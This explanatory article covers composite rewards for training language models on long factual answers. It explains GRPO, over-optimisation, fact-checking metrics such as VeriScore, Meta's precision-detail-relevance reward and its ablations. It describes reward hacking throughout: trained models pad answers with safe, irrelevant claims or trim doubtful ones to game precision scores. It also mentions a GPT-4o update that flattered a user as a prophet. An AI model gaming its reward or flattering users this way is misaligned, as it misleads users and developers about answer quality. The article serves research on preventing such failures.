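# Composite rewards for precision, detail and relevance in language-model training

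## Why is one score not enough to train a language model?

A composite reward is a score for training a language model that combines two or more separate scores. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, an automatic grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The model gets better at whatever the score measures, but qualities outside the score can get worse, so developers sometimes score several qualities together. For example, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes a reward for long factual answers that combines the share of claims that are true, the number of true claims, and a judgement of how well the answer fits the question.

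### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and therefore to every possible response. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing what to write, and adjusts those probabilities. Lambert (2026) describes the training cycle in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The algorithm draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy samples one or more complete responses to it. A grader gives each response a single number, the reward. The algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The cycle repeats with another prompt and the slightly changed policy. Because the reward is one number for the whole response, it doesn't show which sentences raised the score.

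The model already writes well when this stage begins, so developers usually want to keep it near its starting point. Most implementations therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the starting model. Developers can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between each response's log probability under that policy and under the starting model. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. A response that the current policy produces ten times as often as the starting model would adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, to the sum being averaged. The penalty is heaviest on text that the starting model would almost never have written, and a larger β means that more reward is needed to offset the same divergence.

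The Meta group used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO, a common older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. A response's advantage is its own reward minus that average, and the advantage sets the size and direction of the update.

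Suppose a model writes four answers to a request for a biography, and the reward is the share of factual claims in each answer that a checker can confirm. The answers earn 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting the average, 0.8, gives advantages of +0.2, +0.1, 0 and −0.3. The update makes the 1.0 answer more likely, the 0.9 answer somewhat more likely and the 0.5 answer less likely, and it doesn't push the 0.8 answer either way. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.19 here, which gives roughly +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division because it inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers score alike. Lambert notes a drawback of omitting it, which is that a hard prompt on which only one sample succeeds may be just the one that should get a large update. Chen and colleagues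 omit the division and use four responses per prompt.

GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of responses. If all four biographies had earned 1.0, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the reward on that prompt, whether the answers were one sentence or five pages long. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the true ones.

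### When the score and the goal come apart

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so training uses a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the difference between a response's true value and its proxy reward the proxy gap. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't improve the intended quality or that damage it. This doesn't require cunning, because if an easily produced feature of a response goes with high scores, the update rule will make that feature more common.

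Over-optimisation is a related failure that develops during training. At first, training improves both the proxy score and the true quality, but past some point the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model can score very well on prompts it has never seen, because it has learned to satisfy an imperfect metric. Economists and machine-learning researchers call this general pattern Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

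Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, measured the effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality through a training run takes a great many human comparisons, which are expensive, so they replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true one. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

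The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while and then declined. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it, more optimisation makes the answers worse by the gold standard. A simpler method, which samples many answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, also produced a rise and a fall. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat guessing.

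Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects partly for favourable noise, so true quality still rises, but more slowly than the proxy does. If quality and noise have equal variance, it rises half as fast. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has some other distribution or a different mechanism is at work. Wang and colleagues favour a mechanism in which strong optimisation moves the policy towards text that was rare in the grader's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

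The KL penalty did not solve the problem in this experiment. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Lambert holds that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance. Either way, the penalty limits how far a model can move towards an exploit but does not remove it.

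These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold judge was itself a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so the constants should not carry over to current systems. But the shape seems to recur. Lambert presents a 2022 result from Anthropic in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised against one. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

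### Turning a fact-check into a number

For factual writing, the natural proxy is an automatic fact-check. A long answer mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict is too coarse. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the method that later systems follow. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies that a system agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%.

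Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. One language model splits the text into facts, and another checks whether each one is true, preferably against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best variants came within two percentage points of the human score on the systems they suited. But the automatic version checks only whether a fact is true, while the human annotators could also mark it as irrelevant to the prompt. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts stayed in the total and lowered the score. About 15% of PerplexityAI's facts were irrelevant, often because it copied search results wholesale.

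SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), moved beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It extracts claims, rewrites each one to stand alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example), discards those it classifies as not worth checking, and verifies the rest. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found problems with several of these steps. The filter discarded claims that a checker could have verified. The extraction step included everything, even "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also split sentences too finely. From the statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, it derived four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

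VeriScore, their replacement, runs in four steps:

1. A language model moves through the response sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts only verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes one event or state together with the details of time and place that pin it down, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." Advice, opinion and fiction yield no claims.
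2. Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results with titles and snippets.
3. A language model decides whether the results support the claim. Every part of it must hold, so a wrong founding year sinks the whole claim.
4. The program counts the supported claims, F, and all the extracted claims, T. Factual precision is F/T.

Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. Checking the claims was harder. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so the label usually means that ten search snippets did not settle the matter. A reward based on this label would give a true but obscure claim the same value as an invented one, and so favour facts that the web repeats often.

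*VeriFastScore* (2025) tried to speed up the method, choosing it because it covers more kinds of text than the earlier metrics. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still used it as the main measure of factuality.

### The missing denominator

Precision assesses only what a response contains. Recall, the share of relevant facts that the response includes, would account for what it leaves out, but measuring it requires a complete list of the facts a good answer should mention, and no such list exists for an open question. Min and colleagues left recall to future work. As an example of what precision alone can miss, they printed a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how a woman excluded from the succession became queen.

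SAFE and VeriScore replace the list with a constant, K, the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Recall R is F/K, capped at 1, and the final score, F1 at K, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall, or 2PR/(P + R). The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a response needs both high precision and high recall to score well. For each type of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested.

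The four biographies from the GRPO example show what K does. The claim counts are invented, but they fit the precision scores given earlier.

| Answer | Total claims (T) | Supported claims (F) | Precision | F1, K = 20 | F1, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| C | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

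Training on precision alone would most strongly favour answer A, which has three claims. B scores best with K = 20, and C scores best with K = 64, so the choice of K determines what kind of answer the model learns to write. Published scores also vary widely with K. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, lists GPT-4 Turbo at 95.0 with K = 64 and at 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but scored 73.5 with K = 64, which implies a recall of roughly 0.6.

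Chen and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and prefer to report F itself. The published formula caps recall at 1, so their objection that recall can exceed 1 does not apply to it. Their more basic objection holds, because every prompt of a given type has the same K, whether there are five facts to give or a hundred, and because K is a median that the model being tested helps to set. K also does not restore the relevance check that was dropped earlier. The recall term, which Luo and colleagues label "helpfulness", counts true claims on any subject.

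### What each score lets through

Precision is easy to raise by writing less. One correct fact and fifty correct facts both score 1.0, and the single fact is far easier to get right. FActScore skips refusals, so a model can also improve its average by declining hard questions. Min and colleagues found that errors grew more frequent towards the end of a biography in all three systems they tested, and that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure. A model could therefore raise its score without learning anything new, by stopping early or writing only about well-known people.

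A model can also raise its score by padding, because every claim carries equal weight. "Longwood House is a place" counts for as much as the date a company was founded. *Core* (2024) tested metrics like FActScore on obvious and repetitive text and found that they often give it high scores. It proposes a module that picks out the informative claims before scoring, and recommends this above all where models can optimise against the metric. VeriScore's stricter extraction removes some of the worst padding, but safe, dull statements still pass if they are verifiable.

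The evidence that training on precision shortens answers is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which it did, and when they fine-tuned a model on the most precise of ten sampled answers, the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. But when they ran GRPO with precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose, while a judge's preference for the answers fell. A model rewarded only for precision may therefore not exploit the reward in the most obvious way, by making fewer claims.

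A reward for detail has a different weakness. If the reward is simply F, the number of correct facts, false claims carry no penalty, so a model can list everything that might be true and be rewarded for whatever is correct. Adding precision to the reward fixes this but leaves a larger loophole, because the model can still score well with correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment at Meta, the prompt was "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, offered to discuss immigration law instead, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The response had high precision and many correct facts, but the only thing it told the reader about Wildes was his profession.

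Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. If the article contained a hundred supported claims and no errors, F1 would be a perfect 1.0 for any K up to a hundred, whatever the user had asked. A better search engine or a stricter verifier would not lower that score, because the text contains no factual errors.

Catching an irrelevant answer takes a grader that reads the question. In practice that means an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade a response or pick the better of two. Such a judge can be swayed in other ways. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, authoritative tone, tidy formatting and agreement with the user among the features that raise scores from learned graders without improving answers. They add that a model trained on another model's verdicts inherits its blind spots. Lambert describes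 long, confident-sounding answers as a standard result of over-optimisation. He also recalls an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Training data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce such replies.

A judge's preference is also a poor substitute for a fact-check. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, with Qwen-2.5-32B, its counterpart without that training, on six sets of factual questions. QwQ's precision was lower, at 38.3% against 51.4%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers in 68% of the comparisons. QwQ did state more true facts per answer, about 27 against 22, which may partly justify the preference. The same cannot be said of DeepSeek-R1, which was less precise than its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and stated fewer true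 facts, but still won 55% of the time. Neither model had been trained to score well with this judge on these questions. Training a model on such verdicts alone would do little to discourage false claims.

The case for a composite reward depends on the exploits being different. An answer cut to three safe claims scores poorly on detail. The lecture on immigration law keeps its precision and its count, but should lose to an ordinary answer when a judge compares the two. Fluent invention may get a good verdict from the judge but fail the fact-check. The designer wants any exploit that raises one component's weighted score to lower another's by more. Whether this happens depends on the weights and on whether the exploits are in fact separate. A long, polished answer full of true but marginal claims, for example, could improve both the count and the judge's verdict.

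## How does the three-part reward for factual writing work, and what did testing it show?

Chen and colleagues released the first version of their reward for long factual answers in August 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper in 2026, and the group revised the text that July. The reward adds together scores for precision, detail and relevance. The group trained a model of 8 billion parameters with five versions of the reward. The version that produced their main results gives detail a weight of zero, so it rewards only precision and relevance.

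### The formula

The reward starts from VeriScore's two counts, T checkable claims in an answer and F claims with web support. The answer's reward is then

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

where J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's own, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the weights λ and μ. In these experiments λ was 0, 0.01 or 0.1, and μ was 0 or 0.1.

A separate format rule requires the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its final answer inside another. A response that breaks this layout gets −1 regardless of its content. Well-formed responses never score below 0, so a format error always gets the lowest reward. The fact-check and the judge's comparison cover only the final answer, so a false statement in the reasoning does not lower the reward unless the model repeats it in the answer.

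The precision term, F/(T + 1), is close to the share of claims that are supported. Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator so that the formula still works when an answer contains no checkable claims. This also penalises very short answers. An answer with only supported claims scores 0.50 instead of 1.00 if it has one claim, 0.75 if it has three, 0.91 if it has ten and 0.98 if it has fifty.

The detail term, λ log(1 + F), increases with the number of supported claims, F, but each additional claim adds less. With natural logarithms, the first supported claim adds 0.69 to the logarithm and the thirty-first adds only 0.03. Going from 30 supported claims to 60 adds about as much as the first claim did. At 30 supported claims, the whole term is worth 0.03 with λ = 0.01 and 0.34 with λ = 0.1. False claims don't affect this term, so only the precision term discourages guessing.

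The four invented biographies from the earlier examples show the effect. The last three columns leave out the judge.

| Answer | Supported / total | Plain precision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| B | 18 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| C | 32 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| D | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Under plain precision, the three-claim answer A came first. The added 1 drops it to third place even without the detail term, and shrinks its advantage within the group from +0.2 to +0.04. But the effect of the added 1 shrinks quickly as answers get longer. An answer with ten true claims out of ten still scores higher than one with 45 out of 50, by 0.91 to 0.88, and it stays ahead when the detail term is included with λ = 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the longer answer scores higher, by 1.27 to 1.15.

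### The judge

The relevance term compares the new answer with one from the base model, the model before this training. The base model is also the judge. In response to a single prompt, it answers the question itself, then decides whether its own answer or the given one "better follows the user's instructions and provides a higher-quality answer". It therefore judges general quality, which includes more than relevance. The prompt also instructs the judge not to verify facts or let length influence the verdict. Leaving out fact-checking makes sense because the precision term already covers accuracy.

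Chen and colleagues wanted a simple signal of whether the trained model was still at least as helpful as before. Using the base model in both roles also meant they did not have to run another model. They did not try a stronger judge.

Because the verdict is yes or no, an answer that narrowly beats the base model's gets the same 0.1 as one that is far better. GRPO uses only the differences within a group of four answers, so the term has no effect when all four win or all four lose. If two win and two lose, it raises the winners' advantages by 0.05 and lowers the losers' by the same amount. The judge also writes its own answer afresh for each comparison, so the four answers are presumably compared with four different ones, which adds some noise.

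The binary form also allows padding. An answer that is clearly better than the base model's can include some irrelevant material and still win, and one that would lose anyway can include any amount with no further penalty, so padding puts the 0.1 at risk only when the comparison is close.

### When another claim pays

The formula implies a rule for when adding a claim raises the expected reward. The calculation that follows is not in the paper, but it needs only a little algebra. Suppose an answer has F supported claims out of T, and the model adds one that VeriScore will support with probability p. The expected precision term changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2). This is an increase only if

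p > F/(T + 1).

In other words, a new claim pays if it is more likely to pass the check than the answer's current score on the precision term. The detail term adds an expected gain of λp log((F + 2)/(F + 1)), which lowers the break-even probability to

p = [F/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ(T + 2) log((F + 2)/(F + 1))].

| Answer so far | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 supported of 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
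| 10 supported of 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 30 supported of 40 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 supported of 40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Setting λ to 0.01 barely changes the incentive. When 30 of 40 claims are supported, a new claim needs a 73% chance of being supported to raise the expected reward if λ is 0, and a 72% chance if λ is 0.01. Raising λ to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 65%, so it becomes worthwhile to include some claims that would otherwise be left out. Training makes answers that fit these thresholds more common, without the model calculating them.

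The standard also depends on how good the rest of the answer is. The base model gets close to 10 supported claims out of 40 on biographies, and at that level adding a claim with a one-in-four chance of being right still raises the expected reward. An answer with no claims, such as a refusal, scores 0 on both factual terms, as does an answer in which every claim is false. The fact-check therefore never scores a refusal above a guess. Only the judge could favour "I don't know", and it is instructed to ignore accuracy.

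A claim that is certain to pass always raises the precision score, whatever it is about, because F/(T + 1) is always below 1. For the answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the first such claim adds about 0.006, and 25 of them together add 0.10, as much as the judge's verdict can add. A model can therefore improve its precision score by surrounding its doubtful claims with safe ones, without removing any errors.

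### Making the fact-check fast enough

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer. At that rate, checking four answers to each of 4,000 training prompts one at a time would take about three weeks. Chen and colleagues cut the average to under five seconds, so the same job would take less than a day.

The gain came from parallel processing. The new version extracts claims from all of an answer's sentences in one batch instead of going sentence by sentence, runs the web searches in parallel, and then verifies the claims in another batch. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct does both the extraction and the verification.

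*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar speedup in a separate test, where VeriScore took 234.5 seconds in sequence and 10.9 seconds in parallel. Both versions made about 33 searches and processed roughly 335,000 input tokens, so parallel checking saves time but doesn't reduce the work much. The Meta group used 32 H100 graphics processors for fact-checking, 32 for training and eight for generating the answers.

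### From base model to trained model

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues first tried automatically selecting fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but too many of the selected prompts were poor. They then had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?", giving it WildChat prompts and questions from the factuality benchmark LongFact as examples. They set aside 3,000 questions for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

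Supervised fine-tuning came first, to teach the model the reasoning format. The base model wrote ten responses to each question after reading two handwritten examples of careful reasoning. One example, about the Haymarket affair of 1886, includes a starting time for the rally in its reasoning, marks it as uncertain, and leaves it out of the answer. The researchers scored the ten responses with VeriScore and trained the model to imitate the most precise one.

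From there they compared two methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. For each question, the group took the two answers with the largest difference in precision, if they differed by more than 10 percentage points and their lengths were within about 10% of each other. The length condition was meant to stop DPO from learning to prefer shorter answers. This produced 3,700 pairs. The other method, GRPO with the composite reward, scores new answers that the model generates during training.

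The test used six sets of factual questions: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard. For grading, VeriScore's original claim extractor and verifier replaced the Llama-3.3 version used in training, and GPT-4o replaced the base model as judge. The figures below are averages over the six sets, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the base model's.

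| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Almost a third of the claims still lacked support. Chen and colleagues call the improvement a drop in the hallucination rate, though an unsupported claim can be true.

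DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, while the GRPO reward also included the judge's term, so the lower win rate doesn't show that DPO itself was at fault. A GRPO run that used only the precision term is a fairer comparison. It had 69.7% precision, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. On these figures, the change of method accounts for about 6 of the 17 points between DPO's win rate and that of the GRPO run with the judge, and adding the judge's term accounts for the other 11.

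Results also varied considerably around the 54.4% average. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 65.2% of the time on LongFact and 59.8% on Biography. The rate was between 50% and 53% on FAVA, AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard, and 47.1% on Factory-Hard. If each comparison is treated as a coin toss, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for FAVA's 141 questions and 2 for FactBench-Hard's 532, so the three results between 50% and 53% are hard to distinguish from a tie. LongFact may have been the most favorable test for the trained model, since the training prompts were based on questions from another part of the same benchmark.

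Some of the trained model's improvement on Factory-Hard probably comes from choosing safer things to say. Its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, had 22.3% precision and 10.9 supported claims on the same questions. The trained model has only 8 billion parameters and no search tool, so it is unlikely to know more than DeepSeek-V3 about difficult subjects, and a few thousand training questions could hardly have taught it the missing facts. This caution can help readers if the model drops an invented date, but it is less useful if the model replaces the date with a general remark.

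The sample answers in the paper show both. Asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the base model gives a precise founding date, a deadly riot in 1839 and annual visitor numbers for the emergency department, and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model drops these details and adds the street address and the hospital's connection with insulin coma therapy, but it repeats the address and pads the answer with lines about a broad range of medical specialties. Its reasoning includes the sentence "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before", although it could not look anything up.

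No human readers rated the answers, so the evidence that they stayed helpful comes entirely from GPT-4o. Using different graders for training and testing guards against a model that has learned one grader's quirks, but it offers less protection against a weakness both graders share, such as VeriScore's equal credit for trivial and informative claims. Elsewhere in the study, Chen and colleagues asked a larger Llama model to rate how helpful the reasoning was, from 0 to 10. It gave 9 to the vast majority of cases and 8 to the rest. They left these ratings out of their main results because the model might not judge this reliably.

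### What each part contributed

To separate the effects of the three terms, Chen and colleagues trained with five combinations of weights. The table gives their results, again averaged over the six test sets, with the base model for comparison.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
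| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but only because the model made fewer unsupported ones. The rise in supported claims is larger if the run began from the fine-tuned model, as it presumably did, because that model averaged only 17.5. In the ICML abstract, Chen and colleagues write that using a factuality score directly as the reward makes answers less detailed or less relevant. Their ablation supports the statement about relevance, since the win rate fell to 43.5%, but the rise in supported claims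 contradicts the one about detail.

The added 1 in the denominator can't explain much of this, because at 40 claims it changes the score by only about 2%. The rule for adding claims suggests a better explanation, which is that a model can raise its precision by cutting doubtful claims or by adding safe ones. This model seems to have done both. The low win rate fits that explanation, and Chen and colleagues also take it as a sign that some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

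Adding the detail term with λ = 0.01 made the problem worse. The win rate dropped to 36.9%, the lowest in the table, even though this model scored highest of the first three trained versions on both precision and supported claims. When Chen and colleagues examined the answers, they found more statements that were general, correct and irrelevant, which improve both factual scores.

It is odd, though, that such a small weight had such a large effect. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims increases the detail term by only about 0.002, while the accompanying rise in precision adds 0.048 to the reward. Chance may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much two runs with identical settings would have differed.

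The judge's term had the clearest benefit. Adding it to the precision term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer. The resulting model is the main one, and its λ is zero, so training never rewarded it directly for detail. Its higher claim count must have come from the precision term, the judge, or both.

The model trained with all three terms and λ = 0.01 made 13% more supported claims than the headline model, and its win rate was 51.8%. Chen and colleagues consider both versions reasonable and say the choice depends on how much detail the developer wants. However, the sampling error on an average win rate is somewhat over one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. A rate of 51.8% is therefore consistent with no improvement over the base model, and the difference in win rate between the two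 versions could also be due to chance.

Raising λ to 0.1 produced 44.2 supported claims per answer, 88% more than the base model, with precision still at 67.0%, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. GPT-4o was evidently not just rewarding length, since these answers contained the most claims of all and still lost more often than they won. At this weight, the detail term can make up for a lost verdict from the judge, because going from 30 supported claims to about 83 adds 0.1 to the reward. With λ = 0.01, no answer of realistic length could gain that much from the detail term.

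Chen and colleagues point out that 45.7% is still better than the 43.5% from precision alone, and take this as evidence that the judge's term helps even when the detail weight is high. The difference is only 2.2 points, and a run with λ = 0.1 and no judge would test this more directly. The ablation does not include that run, a run on the judge's verdict alone, or any value of μ other than 0 and 0.1.

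### Does the headline reward make padding unprofitable?

In the ablation, the model trained on precision and detail without a judge learned to pad its answers. Putting its scores into the headline reward, which it was not trained on, therefore gives a rough check.

The padded model's precision is 6.4 points higher than the headline model's, which adds 0.064 to its reward. Its win rate is 17.5 points lower, but with μ = 0.1 that subtracts only 0.0175. The padded model therefore scores about 0.047 higher, even though the reward was supposed to discourage padding. On these averages, μ would have to be above roughly 0.37 for the headline model to score higher.

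This is not what either model scored in training, which used different questions and graders. The base model may have penalized padding much more than GPT-4o did. But to cancel out the difference in precision, it would have had to pick the headline model's answers 64 percentage points more often than the padded model's, and GPT-4o's gap was 17.5 points.

The headline run nevertheless produced answers that GPT-4o judged favourably, possibly because the run was short. The model went through its 4,000 questions once, and the judge's verdicts may have steered it away from padding before it found a form of padding that increased the reward more. If so, a longer run with the same reward weights could produce a higher reward but a lower win rate, which would be over-optimisation. Chen and colleagues do not report a longer run. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs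 More Factual?*, tried a shorter one, with about a tenth of the training steps, and did not reproduce the published gains.

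## Have other studies of factual writing found the same?

Other studies agree only in part. Researchers at the University of Washington and at Baidu also found that rewarding accuracy alone produces answers that an LLM judge rates less favorably. Each group used a different remedy from Meta's and reports good results. But when researchers at Peking University and Microsoft trained five models with the three-part reward, precision hardly changed, whereas it had risen by 23 points in Meta's main run. The idea of grading relevance, accuracy and completeness separately is older than these studies.

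### Separate graders for separate faults

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole answers and a single reward model learns to predict their choices. A comparison doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the faults instead, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. They called the method Fine-Grained RLHF.

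The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, and the model also received passages containing the information it needed. So, unlike the Meta experiment, the task was closer to reading comprehension than to recalling facts. A small model, T5-large, was fine-tuned with supervision on 1,000 of the 3,853 training questions, and annotators marked errors in its answers to the rest. Marking errors took about six minutes a question, no longer than comparing answers in pairs. The annotators also agreed more often about particular faults than about which answer was better.

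The three graders each score a different length of text:

- The relevance grader gives each clause +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- The factuality grader does the same for each sentence, with −1 for facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support.
- The completeness grader gives the whole answer one score, which it learned from pairs of answers where one left out less than the other.

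With the standard weights, and before the KL penalty, an answer's total reward is

R = 0.3 × (sum over clauses) + 0.5 × (sum over sentences) + 0.3 × (completeness).

The training algorithm, PPO, receives each score at the end of the relevant clause or sentence, which shows roughly which text caused a penalty. Meta's reward is a single number for the whole answer.

Because the first two terms are sums rather than averages, longer answers can collect more reward. A true sentence consisting of one irrelevant clause earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so including it still raises the total. With two irrelevant clauses, it earns −0.1. Of the three graders, only the relevance grader discourages true padding, and at these weights it does so only when a sentence contains enough of it.

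Annotators then judged answers to 200 test questions. The model trained with three graders made fewer factual errors than one trained on a single preference score. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a difference of 61 wins to 49 that could easily be chance. Training on the single preference score made answers irrelevant or repetitive more often than before. Training with the three graders avoided this but improved relevance little.

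### Relevance and completeness pull in opposite directions

Wu and colleagues also trained models with one grader removed. In the table, relevance is the share of clauses that the relevance grader passed, and factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality grader passed. Completeness is the completeness grader's raw score, and ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written answer. Lengths are relative to the model trained with all three graders.

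| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 | 95 |
| All three graders | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.3 | 100 |
| No relevance grader | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 176 |
| No factuality grader | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.2 | 77 |
| No completeness grader | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.6 | 92 |

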